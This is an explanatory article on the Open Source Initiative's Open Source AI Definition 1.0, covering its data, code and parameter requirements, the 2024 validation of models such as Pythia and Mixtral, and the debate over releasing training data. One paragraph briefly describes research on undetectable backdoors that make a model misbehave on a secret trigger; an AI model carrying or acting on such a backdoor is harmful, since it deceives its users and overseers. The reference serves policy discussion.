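# The Open Source AI Definition and the models tested against it

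## What the definition requires

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) sets out what a developer must release before an artificial intelligence system counts as open source. The Open Source Initiative (2024), or OSI, a nonprofit founded in 1998, announced version 1.0 on 28 October 2024 at a conference in Raleigh, North Carolina. OSI already maintained the Open Source Definition, the equivalent for ordinary software, and it approves the licences that satisfy it. In the two years before the announcement, large technology companies had released AI models under "open" licences they wrote themselves. *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (Benhamou and Reymond, 2025) reports that many of these releases left out training data and documentation, or restricted who could use the model. Critics call this open-washing. The term also mattered to lawmakers, because the European Union's AI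 Act exempts open source AI from some of its obligations.

### The missing equivalent of source code

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and edit. For many programs, a compiler then translates it into machine instructions. Someone who has only the compiled program can run it but will struggle to change it. Point 2 of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) therefore requires a program to come with source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. Deliberately obfuscated code and preprocessor output do not qualify.

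A trained AI model has no such text. The developer collects training data, such as web pages, photographs or medical records, and writes training code. That code repeatedly runs the data through the model and adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve the model's output. After training, the model can run without the data. It needs the parameters, a specification of how they fit together (the architecture) and code to produce outputs (the inference code).

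What an engineer needs in order to change a model depends on the change. To teach it a new skill, it is often enough to train the existing parameters a little further on new examples. *What is Open Source AI* (Maffulli, 2025), a slide deck by the executive director of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) at the time, records the objection that people have built thousands of derivatives of Meta's Llama models without Meta's training code. To remove a category of material from everything a model has learned, an engineer may have to train it again from the start, and the existing parameters are little help with that. According to OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody clearly knew what the preferred form for modifying a model was when work on a definition began.

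OSI started coordinating that work in 2022 with podcasts and panel discussions. In late 2023, workshop participants in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa adapted the freedoms of free software to AI. Early in 2024, four working groups each studied one system and voted on which components its users would need. OSI's *How was Open Source AI defined?* lists the resulting drafts, from 0.0.5 in February to 0.0.9 in August. Volunteers meanwhile checked existing models against some of these drafts. Two release candidates preceded version 1.0 in October. The original plan was to finish in 2025. But according to OSI's report on the process, partners feared that by then the term would have lost all meaning or EU regulators would have defined it themselves, so the board set a deadline of October 2024. Two years later, according to OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), OSI held the first of a series of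 meetings on the definition's future.

### Four freedoms, three elements

Version 1.0 requires that everyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works and inspect its components, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without modifications. OSI derived these four freedoms from the Free Software Definition. "Any purpose" has no exceptions, so Meta's licence for Llama 2, which excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, disqualifies the model regardless of its data. Responsible AI Licenses fail for the same reason, because they forbid uses such as discrimination or defamation.

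Nobody can exercise these freedoms without the preferred form for making modifications. For machine-learning systems, OSI defines that form as Data Information, Code and Parameters, and a developer must supply all three.

Data Information is an account of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It must include a complete description of all the data, including data the developer cannot share. The description must cover the data's origin, scope and characteristics, and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered it. The developer must also list all training data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get it.

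Benhamou and Reymond, legal scholars at the University of Geneva, call the disclosure requirement "rather expansive" and point out that it has no exception for trade secrets. They also consider it stricter than the AI Act's rule that providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content. The standard that the disclosure has to meet is vaguer. OSI explains that a skilled person is anyone with the current knowledge, experience and competence for the job. But it doesn't specify how close a rebuilt system must come to the original to be "substantially equivalent", so two competent reviewers could easily disagree.

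Code means the complete source code used to train and run the system. This includes the programs that processed and filtered the data, the training code with its settings, the validation and testing code, the inference code, the architecture, and supporting libraries such as the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that a language model handles. The requirement goes further than the rule for software, where a developer need not supply the compiler. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) says this is because compilers are standardised and training code is not, so an outsider cannot substitute another tool for the developer's own. OSI adds in *The Open Source AI Definition RC1 is available for comments*, its post on the first release candidate, that corporations do not release this code because training is where the innovation is happening.

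Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, along with other configuration settings. OSI adds that a release "might include" checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training, and the final optimizer state, which is the set of values the training procedure tracks as it adjusts the parameters. These are only examples, so a release without them can presumably still pass.

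The legal conditions vary by element. Code must be available under "OSI-approved licenses", while Data Information and Parameters need "OSI-approved terms". OSI chose the looser word because it is unclear whether copyright covers learned parameters, and if it does not, a copyright licence may be the wrong legal tool. OSI takes no position on that question. It requires an explicit assertion, published with the parameters, that they are freely available to all, and it will approve only terms that protect the four freedoms.

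The terms may also be copyleft, which requires anyone who releases a modified version to use the same terms. OSI gives the example of a consortium that owns both a dataset and the training code and uses copyleft terms to tie them together, though no legal document for doing so existed when OSI wrote. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation asked OSI to approve a licence for models, data and weights, according to Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Submits OpenMDW for Open-Source Review*. Richard Fontana, quoted in a reply by Dolan (2026) in *For Approval*, warned OSI against classifying it as an "AI license" and applying a looser standard for that reason.

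All these requirements apply to parts of a system as well as to the whole. A developer who publishes only parameters and calls them "open source weights" must also provide the Data Information and the Code used to produce them. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. OSI treats this category as separate from open source AI, even when the parameters have an OSI-approved licence.

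### Four classes of training data

The definition mentions public, obtainable and unshareable data but does not explain the terms at length. The Open Source Initiative explains them in its FAQ, which sorts training data into four classes by the legal constraints on it. A developer may train an open source system on data from any of these classes.

| Class | What it covers | What the developer owes, according to the FAQ |
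|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, preserve, modify and reshare | The data itself |
| Public | Data that others can inspect for as long as it remains available | Full details of where to obtain it, plus Data Information in case it disappears |
| Obtainable | Data that others can get, possibly for a fee | Full details of where to obtain it |
| Unshareable | Data that the developer cannot share for explainable reasons, such as personal information | A detailed description of what it is, how the developer collected it and what its characteristics are |

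The boundaries between categories of data depend on local law. A work in the public domain in one country may not be in another, and the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) cites the Italian state's copyright on the statue of David as an example. A developer could therefore treat a photograph of the statue as open data in one country but as more restricted in Italy. Version 1.0 has no rule for which country's law applies.

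### A hospital's model

Medicine is OSI's standard example of a field where developers cannot share their data. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their records and still not want those records on the internet. Suppose, then, that a hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. It uses scans of its own patients, an openly licensed collection of scans, images from a public website that does not allow republication, and a labelled set that it bought from a vendor. To call the result open source, the hospital must publish:

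- the parameters, under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share them;
- the code that cleaned and filtered the scans, the training code with its settings, and the code that runs the model;
- a complete description of the patient scans, which would reasonably include the years they cover, the mix of patients, the rules for including or rejecting a scan, and the procedure by which radiologists labelled them;
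- the address of the public website, and the name of the vendor's dataset with directions for buying it;
- the openly licensed scans themselves, if the FAQ governs, or a listing of where to find them, if the definition's own wording does.

Under the Open Source AI Definition, the developer of a medical imaging model may withhold patient scans, images from a vendor and its own copies of images from a website. It must disclose its labelling procedure, even if it considers that a trade secret, and it must let insurance companies use the model.

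OSI envisions a second hospital using the description of the private scans to assemble a dataset "with identical structure" from its own patients and retrain the model. Someone without patient data could leave out the private scans and retrain on the rest. Either approach produces a working model, though it may be quite different from the original if the second hospital treats mostly children or if the private scans made up most of the original data.

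### Where OSI's own texts diverge

The last item on the hospital's list has two versions because OSI has stated the data rule in two ways. The definition requires descriptions and listings of the data, but its text does not oblige developers to release any. In the FAQ, OSI writes that open data "must be shared" and counts "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form. In January 2025, Maffulli summarised the requirement as a complete list of the data "and the actual dataset, when allowed". Later that year, OSI described it as the complete training data, or detailed information where the data cannot be distributed.

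Outside readers have mostly relied on the definition itself. Benhamou and Reymond conclude that it does not require the data. Open Future, a digital policy organisation that broadly welcomed the definition, reaches the same conclusion in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024).

The discrepancy matters a great deal for data that a developer owns, could lawfully publish and has never published. It matters little for an openly licensed dataset that is already online, because a link is nearly as useful as a second copy. Suppose a company pays people to write 50,000 example answers for training a chatbot. The answers are not publicly available or supplied by a third party, and neither privacy law nor anyone else's copyright prevents the company from publishing them. The definition's wording would require the company to provide a complete description of the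 answers, while the FAQ's wording would require it to provide the answers themselves. A developer could probably rely safely on the weaker duty, because OSI's board approved the definition and the FAQ is a commentary on it.

OSI seems to have wanted the stronger one. In its post on release candidate 1, OSI admitted it had "failed to make clear" the basic requirement that "if you can share the data ...". It said it had already made adjustments and would look for better wording in the second candidate. Neither that candidate nor version 1.0 contains such a sentence.

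Release candidate 1 of *The Open Source AI Definition* called for "a detailed description" of all training data. In release candidate 2, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) changed this to "the complete description" and replaced a reference to data cleaning with the broader "data processing and filtering". Version 1.0 keeps both changes. Earlier drafts were more lenient. In draft 0.0.8, from May 2024, OSI listed training datasets as optional, and the information only had to let a skilled person recreate an equivalent system "using the same or similar data". OSI had removed that phrase by release candidate 1, although Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla still quoted it in OSI's press release for version 1.0. In draft 0.0.9, OSI's *Checklist to evaluate machine learning systems* accepted any one of four items for the data element: the datasets, a research paper, a technical report or a data card, which summarizes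 a dataset's contents.

The checklist for version 1.0 keeps the same four items but drops the rule that one of them is enough. OSI explains in the checklist that releasing the datasets should satisfy the data requirement. If the developer hasn't released them, a reviewer has to "extrapolate" from the other documents whether they amount to Data Information. OSI lists this step among the checklist's known limitations.

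## Which models passed, and how they were tested

According to a report by the Open Source Initiative (OSI) on the process, one of the board's conditions for the definition was that some existing AI systems should already qualify, to give developers and others a reference. In the spring and summer of 2024, OSI therefore asked volunteers to check real systems against the drafts, in what it called the validation phase. The call for volunteers, in OSI's *Open Source AI Definition* weekly update of 6 May, aimed to confirm that the definition worked as intended and to understand where it failed.

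OSI also had particular results in mind. Its working hypothesis was that a definition without a dataset requirement could still admit Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, and exclude Grok, Phi and Llama. Checking a definition against clear cases is reasonable, but the results then mainly test the draft and are weaker evidence about any single model.

### Eleven components and a spreadsheet

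Reviewers did most of their work in May 2024, using draft 0.0.8. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the draft's checklist. It proposes grading a model's completeness (how many components the developer releases) separately from its openness (how permissive the licences are), and a complete release under this scheme includes the datasets. OSI made the datasets optional and required eleven other components.

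Of the eleven items, five are information about the data and the training methods, four are code, and two are the architecture and the parameters.

Each system had its own sheet in a public spreadsheet, with a row for each component. The reviewer had to find and link to the licence, research paper or other document that covered the component, then judge whether it allowed people to use, study, modify and share that component. For inference code, this can take a minute, because the reviewer just finds the licence file in the repository and checks that OSI has approved the licence. For the method of cleaning the data, the reviewer might find three paragraphs in a PDF with no licence, and would then have to decide whether anyone may modify and share them. The procedure did not involve running a model or its training code.

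### The reviewers

The first reviews covered four systems that OSI's working groups had already studied. The *Report of working group document review* (2024) lists the reviewers. Two Meta employees reviewed Llama 2 alongside Stefano Zacchiroli of the Polytechnic Institute of Paris and Victor Lu, an independent consultant. Three EleutherAI staff and one outsider, Seo-Young Isabelle Hwang of Samsung, reviewed Pythia. BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research project, had one reviewer from its own governance group and one from outside. OpenCV, a computer vision library, had one outside reviewer, who had not finished by April.

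In May, volunteers reviewed seven more systems, this time without the developers. Amanda Casari and Abdoulaye Diack of Google reviewed OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Jaan Li of the University of Tartu, who was also BLOOM's outside reviewer, was the only reviewer for Google's T5. Two systems were added later. LLM360, a project that publishes language models together with their training materials, submitted its own. Merlijn Sebrechts of Ghent University asked to audit Viking, a model for the Nordic languages, because its developer called it open source.

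That made thirteen systems. OSI wanted at least one unaffiliated reviewer for each, but LLM360's only reviewer, Victor Miller, worked for LLM360. *Draft v0.0.8 Review from LLM360* lists five models, three of them fine-tuned versions of the other two. OSI published results only for the two base models, Amber and CrystalCoder, so two of the five systems that eventually passed were reviewed only by their own developer.

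### What stopped them

Mer Joyce, a consultant OSI hired to run the process, described the reviewers' difficulties in *Initial Report on Definition Validation* (2024). Without the developers' help, reviewers had to search for every document themselves, and most left many cells blank. Code for a single component could be in several repositories, and its documentation in several reports or blog posts. Some checklist rows also combined separate items, such as "Training, validation and testing code", though a developer might release only the training code.

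Casari and Diack reported difficulty reviewing OLMo, which should have been easy because it was a recent release whose blog posts and repositories were mostly current and linked to one another. They found no single place that listed the components and their licences, and they often couldn't tell whether a row referred to a publication, a white paper or source code. Some white papers had no copyright statement.

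The reviewers also did not feel equipped to judge whether a licence on anything other than software met OSI's standard, and asked OSI's licensing committee for a list of those that did, perhaps drawn up with Creative Commons. The lack of such a list was a serious gap. Draft 0.0.8 required an OSI-approved licence for five components, which a reviewer could look up. For the other six, it required terms that were "compliant" or "conformant" with the Open Source Definition, which was written for software. OSI explained the two words during the exercise, but reviewers still asked for more guidance. White and colleagues argue that parameters are a kind of data and that open-data licences suit them better than software licences, but reviewers would still have needed to know which open-data licences counted.

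Much of the analysis was incomplete by the end of May, according to the slides for the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition Online public townhall* (2024). Maffulli wrote on the forum that if expert volunteers could not find the components, OSI could not really evaluate the systems or test its hypothesis. He suggested surveying developers, but doubted that Meta, Mistral or xAI would respond.

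When a forum member later asked for a final write-up, Joyce replied that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) had not got much further without the developers, and posted a screenshot of the results so far. According to the forum index, the thread was last active on 9 September 2024, seven weeks before version 1.0 of the definition. OSI later reported that most volunteers never completed their reviews or reached a conclusion.

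### The results

OSI nevertheless published results for twelve models.

| Model and developer | Reviewers | Training data | Licence for the parameters | OSI's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | Three from EleutherAI, one from Samsung | The Pile, released | Apache 2.0 | Passed |
| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | Two from Google | Dolma, released | Apache 2.0 | Passed |
| Amber (LLM360) | One from LLM360 | A mix of seven sources, released | Apache 2.0 | Passed |
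| CrystalCoder (LLM360) | One from LLM360 | A mix of English text and code, released | Apache 2.0 | Passed |
| T5 (Google) | One from the University of Tartu | C4, released | Apache 2.0 | Passed |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | One from its governance group, one from Tartu | ROOTS, partly released | Responsible AI License | Would probably pass with other terms |
| StarCoder2 (BigCode) | None listed | Mainly The Stack v2, released | Responsible AI License | Would probably pass with other terms |
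| Falcon (Technology Innovation Institute) | One from Nutanix, one from LINAGORA | Mainly RefinedWeb, partly released | Apache 2.0 or the institute's own licence, depending on the version | Would probably pass with other terms |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | Two from Meta, two from outside | Withheld | Meta's own licence | Failed, no individual reason |
| Grok (xAI) | Two consultants | Withheld | Apache 2.0 | Failed, no individual reason |
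| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | One from Samsung | Withheld | MIT | Failed, no individual reason |
| Mixtral (Mistral) | One each from the OpenInfra Foundation, LINAGORA and Oxford | Withheld | Apache 2.0 | Failed over data pre-processing code |

Three of the four failing models have parameters under OSI-approved licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT, but their developers published little about how they made the models. BLOOM and StarCoder2 have far fuller releases, but their licences forbid certain uses. White and colleagues classify BLOOM as "source-available" for this reason.

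The Open Source Initiative gave one explanation for all the failing models, writing in its report that they "lack required components". Its FAQ adds that the cause may be their legal terms, or both problems together. In their releases, Meta, xAI and Microsoft each published parameters but not the training code or a detailed account of the data. Meta's licence would have disqualified Llama 2 anyway.

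In the Open Source Initiative's *Members Newsletter* (2024) for June, Maffulli counted Falcon among the systems that OSI had expected to fail and that were failing. By version 1.0 of the definition, OSI had moved Falcon to the group that needed only new legal terms, but OSI has not said what changed or which Falcon it meant. The 7- and 40-billion-parameter models already had an Apache licence, so the second verdict makes most sense if OSI meant a later version under its developer's own licence. But the developer does not appear to have published the training code for any version, and if it has not, the June verdict was right.

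The published record has other gaps. StarCoder2 has a result but no named reviewer, while Arctic, OpenCV and Viking have reviewers but no result. In January 2025, Maffulli presented a longer list of examples under the heading "early results". It included GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, K2 and Molmo, none of which appears in OSI's list of reviews, and it left out T5.

### Pythia and Mixtral, component by component

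The reviewers' entries for Pythia are in the spreadsheet, but OSI's written reports give only the overall result. The table below compares what EleutherAI and Mistral published with the eleven requirements of draft 0.0.8.

| Required component | Pythia | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Described, with settings for each model | Few details |
| Scope of the data | 22 named sources, each described | "Multilingual" |
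| Provenance of the data | Given for each source | The open web |
| Labelling procedures | Not applicable, because the text has no labels | Not applicable to the base model |
| Cleaning method | Described for each source | Not disclosed |
| Data pre-processing code | Published | Not published |
| Training, validation and testing code | Published | Not published |
| Inference code | Published | Published |
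| Supporting libraries and tools | Published, including the tokenizer | Tokenizer published |
| Architecture | Published | Published |
| Parameters | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

Pythia fits the checklist well because EleutherAI built it for research on how language models change during training. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each model and tools to reconstruct the order of the training data. An engineer who suspects that one data source caused a fault in Pythia can inspect that source and, with enough computing power, retrain the model without it.

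An engineer can run Mixtral, inspect its architecture and train it further on new examples. But the engineer can't remove a source from its training data, because nobody outside Mistral knows what the sources were.

OSI's recorded reason for failing Mixtral is much narrower than the table suggests. Three volunteers had reviewed the model, but Joyce based her decision on a public list rating the openness of language models, which a forum member had pointed out to her. She marked Mixtral as failing because its data pre-processing code had no OSI-approved licence. One missing component is enough to fail a model, so she did not need to check further. But a reader who saw only this reason might think Mistral could fix the problem by publishing a few scripts.

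### What the results can support

The reviewers tested the models against drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, and OSI lists their results in its FAQ for version 1.0. The differences between those drafts and version 1.0 probably matter little for the five models that passed, because their developers published the training data and can meet a stricter requirement for information about it. The developers of BLOOM and Falcon published only part of their training data, and nobody has shown that their documentation is complete enough for version 1.0.

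No one checked whether the information was good enough to build a similar system, which is the standard that Data Information has to meet. Jason Brooks, a forum member, asked about this. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary of 3 June, Maffulli answered that the phase would establish whether the required components were available, and that their availability would enable someone to recreate the system. This answer assumes that the available components would be sufficient, which was the point in question. Brooks replied that he would like to see people rebuild and modify a qualifying model, even a toy one, but the thread contains no example of this.

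OSI has since stated in its FAQ that the working groups considered training code and data-processing code more important than training data for modifying a system, and that the validation phase "validated" that result. It is hard to see how it could have, because the volunteers read licences and papers and did not modify any systems.

The results also don't show whether OSI was right to leave datasets out of the requirements. The developers of all five passing models had released their training data, so the same five would have passed if draft 0.0.8 had required this, unless the rule also demanded that the data be free of legal disputes. OSI's report describes Pythia's dataset as "legally challenged in the US". The tests included no system like the hospital's X-ray model, with open code and private scans, so they didn't test the allowance for unshareable data.

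In 2025, a post on OSI's forum, *The Open Source AI Definition used in the wild*, asked whether anyone knew of a system whose developer had released the training code and complete data-processing code but not the datasets. The one reply was about something else. So, several months after OSI adopted the definition, the post turned up no example of its most disputed feature. Such a system may still exist, since few people may have seen the post.

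OSI calls the results "a learning moment" and says they are not certifications of any kind. It will continue to review legal documents but not individual AI systems, just as it doesn't review individual software projects. The validation phase seems to have strengthened that preference. In its report, OSI cites the difficulty of the reviews as a reason to keep certifying licences, and concludes that certifying a system would need the developer's cooperation.

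### Whether the datasets are still available

Amber's data is the easiest to confirm. As of July 2026, LLM360's *Amber* page still linked to the full training sequence, about 1.26 trillion tokens, and to 360 checkpoints. More than half of the tokens come from RefinedWeb, the dataset used to train Falcon. The files store text as numbers that must be decoded with the tokenizer, but they preserve the order used in training. LLM360 released both Amber and CrystalCoder under Apache 2.0 and also published CrystalCoder's data.

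Google trained T5 on C4 and published a script that rebuilds the dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Most people use a ready-made copy that the Allen Institute for AI has hosted since 2021. The institute also distributes Dolma, the dataset it used to train OLMo.

The Pile is in a worse position because one of its 22 sources, Books3, consists of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site. In July 2023, the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, used takedown notices to remove copies of The Pile from the web. Other people then made versions without the disputed material, which are useful but contain less data than EleutherAI used. The full dataset was already hard to obtain lawfully ten months before most of the reviews.

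Maffulli knew that released data can change or disappear. The Open Source Initiative's weekly update reports that in June 2024 he objected to a good openness rating for a chat model based on Pythia, because its dataset had no fixed versions and some of its links were stale. OSI relies on Data Information to make up for data that disappears. The missing books in The Pile would be a fair test of that idea on a model that OSI already counts as open source, but the test would need a much larger budget than the volunteers had.

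## Must the training data itself be released?

OSI's test of existing models could not settle whether a definition should require releasing the training data. People had been debating this since early 2024, mostly on OSI's public forum, and much of the debate was about law and engineering.

### The case for leaving the data out

OSI's first argument is that data is not source code. Developers usually change a language model without using its original training data. They fine-tune it, which means training it briefly on new examples, as was done to make the many Llama derivatives. A data scientist in the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* wrote that access to the dataset would be ideal but that in practice developers can manage without it.

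The legal argument is stronger. A developer may be allowed to train on a work but have no right to republish it. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, privacy law, database rights and trade secrets can restrict data sharing, as can copyright. The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, appears to be legal to share in Japan, is in dispute in the United States and has an unclear status in the European Union. If a model needed a shareable dataset to be open source, Pythia might be open source only in Japan. It would also be unclear what should happen to applications built on a model if a court later ordered its data offline.

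Some models have no single dataset to release. In federated learning, several hospitals can train one model together, each on its own records, by exchanging parameter updates. Nobody collects the records in one place. A rule requiring release of the training data would exclude this model even if the hospitals published all their code.

OSI also worries about incentives, because requiring data release would further burden developers who disclose their data. It suspects that closed developers trained on the same disputed material as The Pile, but this is hard to prove because they don't disclose theirs. In its FAQ, OSI says that a rule allowing only open data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. Free software has made compromises before. The GNU project, for example, allowed free programs to rely on proprietary system libraries when there was no alternative.

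### The case for requiring it

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a US nonprofit that supports free software projects, objects that the public cannot reproduce a system without its training set. *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (Kühn, 2024) blames OSI's insistence that some existing systems should already qualify. Kühn argues that this favoured companies that stood to gain from having their products called open source, and that OSI should have published only recommendations until the field was better understood.

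In *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*, Mo Zhou, a developer of the Debian operating system, considers a model that starts inserting advertisements into its answers. If ordinary open source software did this, anyone could delete the code that displays the advertisements and recompile. Zhou argues that when a model's training data is hidden, only the original developer can find the cause and produce a clean version.

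Researchers also need the data to study a model. A participant in the forum thread on requiring data cited *What's In My Big Data?*, which searched open training sets and found material from well-known benchmarks in several of them. A model trained on those sets may score well on the benchmarks because it has seen the questions. Without the data, outsiders can only guess from the model's behaviour whether this has happened.

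Another forum member, in *We heard you*, warned of hidden backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it receives a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, shows that a simple class of models can be given a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with the training data. A suspicious user could still train a replacement on the data.

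Critics also say the exemption lets developers hide their sources. A developer who conceals a source breaks the rule on Data Information, but outsiders cannot check a description against data they cannot see. Sam Johnston, who runs an open source AI project and was the most persistent critic on the forum, called the exemption an unenforceable loophole for this reason.

As for the shortage of lawful data, one forum member's answer was to invest time and money in open datasets before lowering the standard.

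### Access under any licence, or none

In *The OSAID requires training data to be shared*, Johnston proposed that developers give access to the datasets under any licence, or with no licence at all. This wording comes from the Model Openness Framework, the source of OSI's checklist. Johnston called requiring openly licensed data "a bridge too far for now". If developers gave access to the datasets, software could do much of the checking by testing whether each link still works and whether the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, matches the one the developer published.

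The proposal would have admitted Pythia and the other passing models without requiring anyone to clear the rights to billions of web pages. It would also be far easier to enforce than the "skilled person" standard. But it would not remove the legal problem, because developers who have no right to redistribute a book infringe copyright by posting it, whatever licence they attach. It would also still exclude the hospital's X-ray model and anything made by federated learning, unless it made an exception for private data. Such an exception would bring back some of the difficulty of checking what a developer withholds.

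### Did the drafters agree?

OSI has partly justified the exemption with a vote its four working groups held in January and February 2024. A member could vote for the same component up to four times, once for each freedom. Joyce, OSI's consultant, added up the votes for each component and compared the total with μ, the mean across components. *Report on working group recommendations* gives the result.

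| Votes for the component | Recommendation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2μ or more | Required | Parameters, architecture, inference code, training code |
| 1.5μ to 2μ | Likely required | Data preprocessing code |
| μ to 1.5μ | Maybe required | Training datasets, testing datasets, research paper |
| 0.5μ to μ | Likely not required | Model card, most data documentation |
| Less than 0.5μ | Not required | Data card, technical report |

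For draft 0.0.6, Joyce set the cutoff just above "maybe required" because the votes showed "a pretty big drop-off" between the preprocessing code and the datasets. This left the datasets out.

In September 2024, Johnston recounted the votes in the groups' reports and found 28 for training datasets, compared with OSI's count of 20: three from the Llama 2 group, four from Pythia's, ten from OpenCV's and eleven from BLOOM's. The totals differed because OSI had let the Llama 2 group cast negative votes, which cancelled positive votes from the other groups. Under this rule, a Llama 2 group member who thought people need the data to study and modify a model, but not to use or share it, could cast two positive votes and two negative ones.

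Something like this may have happened to Zacchiroli, the computer scientist who also reviewed Llama 2. He had consistently voted that people need the data to study and modify a model, but by Johnston's count he had cast more negative votes across all components than anyone else. Zacchiroli replied that if that was right, the voting system was "nonsense". Johnston also reported that a Meta lawyer in the group had voted against requiring data every time.

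OSI conceded the error and apologised. Joyce explained that she had dropped negative votes after the Llama 2 group because they complicated the process. OSI agreed that every −1 from that group should count as 0.

Johnston also concluded that the corrected votes supported a data requirement, but that is much less clear. The 27 rows Johnston posted total 529 votes, so μ is about 19.6. Training datasets received 28 votes, or 1.43μ, which leaves them in the "maybe" band, two votes short of "likely required".

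Johnston got training datasets past the threshold by merging them with testing datasets, which added four votes for a total of 32, and placed the result in the "required" band. Under OSI's rule, 32 votes is about 1.6μ, which is only "likely required", though that would still have passed the threshold. Adding the votes in the two rows gives 55, or 2.7μ, but counts many votes twice.

Merging other rows lowers the datasets' vote count relative to μ. Johnston pointed out that the datasets had received more votes than "training, validation and testing code", a required component with only 25 votes. But Johnston's list also has separate rows for training code, validation code and test code, with 21 votes in total, while OSI's published list has a single entry for all of these. Combining the four rows gives the code 46 votes and raises μ to 22, so the datasets drop to about 1.3μ. The recount therefore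 can't show whether the groups wanted a data requirement.

It does weaken the reason for drawing the line where Joyce drew it. In Johnston's rows, preprocessing code has 35 votes, supporting tools 30, training datasets 28 and testing datasets 27, so there is no obvious sharp drop just above the datasets. OSI's later account of the vote is also doubtful. In May 2024, it wrote that reviewers had ranked the datasets below training code and "data transparency requirements". Yet in the working groups' own results, the data card and other data documentation ranked below the datasets, and preprocessing code was the only data-related component that ranked above them.

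Zacchiroli described the groups as split 50/50 and asked OSI to stop presenting the outcome as their consensus. He regarded the exemption as a political and pragmatic decision that OSI was entitled to make. An OSI representative largely accepted this and said that the process was never meant to be democratic and that the vote had only supplied a working hypothesis. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it means OSI can't also cite the vote as support for it. As of May 2026, OSI's page on the process still described the thresholds without mentioning the correction or the "maybe" band, which included the training datasets.

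### What modification needs

OSI is mostly right that developers don't need the original training data to fine-tune a model. The data might help them avoid degrading the model's existing knowledge, but many people fine-tune models well without it.

The two sides disagree about how much retraining from scratch matters. In the thread on requiring data, Maffulli said he did not expect anybody to rebuild OLMo or Pythia just to check the build, since retraining is expensive and doesn't produce identical parameters. He did see a reason to retrain when working around a bug or security flaw would cost more than retraining. Julia Ferraioli, who had opened the thread, answered that a rebuilt model only needs to behave the same statistically, and that wider adoption depends on people being able to rebuild models, even if nobody does so now.

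The same thread mentions RedPajama, the closest thing to a test of whether a model can be rebuilt from a description of its data. In 2023, the company Together and its partners used Meta's published account of the data for the first Llama model to assemble a similar dataset of about 1.2 trillion tokens. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on it, which scored somewhat below Meta's. Maffulli considered this building a new model, while his opponent in the exchange considered it an attempted replication hampered by Meta's secrecy. Meta's account was much less detailed than Data Information would have to be, so the result suggests that a good description can get a skilled team fairly close, at considerable cost.

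The critics' case is strongest when someone wants to remove something from a model. The data scientist who favoured OSI's position noted that researchers can make a model "unlearn" material without the original data, but the material often comes back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to a set of facts and then fine-tuned the model on some of them. The fine-tuning restored 88% of the model's original accuracy on the remaining facts.

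Filtering the data before training works better than adding safeguards afterward. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological weapons from a training set and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The models resisted as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

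Zhou's advertising model falls somewhere in between. An engineer could probably suppress the advertisements by fine-tuning, but couldn't be confident that no unusual prompt would bring them back. To remove the source of the advertisements and retrain, the engineer needs the training data or a very close substitute. A description of the data can be enough to assemble that substitute when the source is a public website, which the engineer can leave out. A description is much less useful when the fault is in private data, because the engineer can't inspect the records to find it.

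So the preferred form depends on the modification. In a 2025 exchange on Debian's mailing list, participants still disagreed about whether it was the parameters or the training data. OSI's choice serves the most common changes well. But source code also lets programmers make rare changes, and the Open Source Definition has never limited them to common ones.

### Models built on data that others can get

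A requirement to release training data would be hard to defend if nobody could build a good model under it. Whether that is possible depends on whether the data must only be downloadable or must also be openly licensed, because a dataset can be free to download while most of its texts are still under copyright.

Developers have shown that they can release training data if it only has to be downloadable. In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, together with its training data of about 6 trillion tokens. The institute reported that the reasoning version of the larger model came close to the performance of Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. It released an improved version, Olmo 3.1, the following month.

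Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. They trained its 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens of public data, leaving out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and published the scripts for rebuilding the dataset. On a set of language and common-sense tests that did not cover mathematics or programming, it averaged 67.5%, against 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

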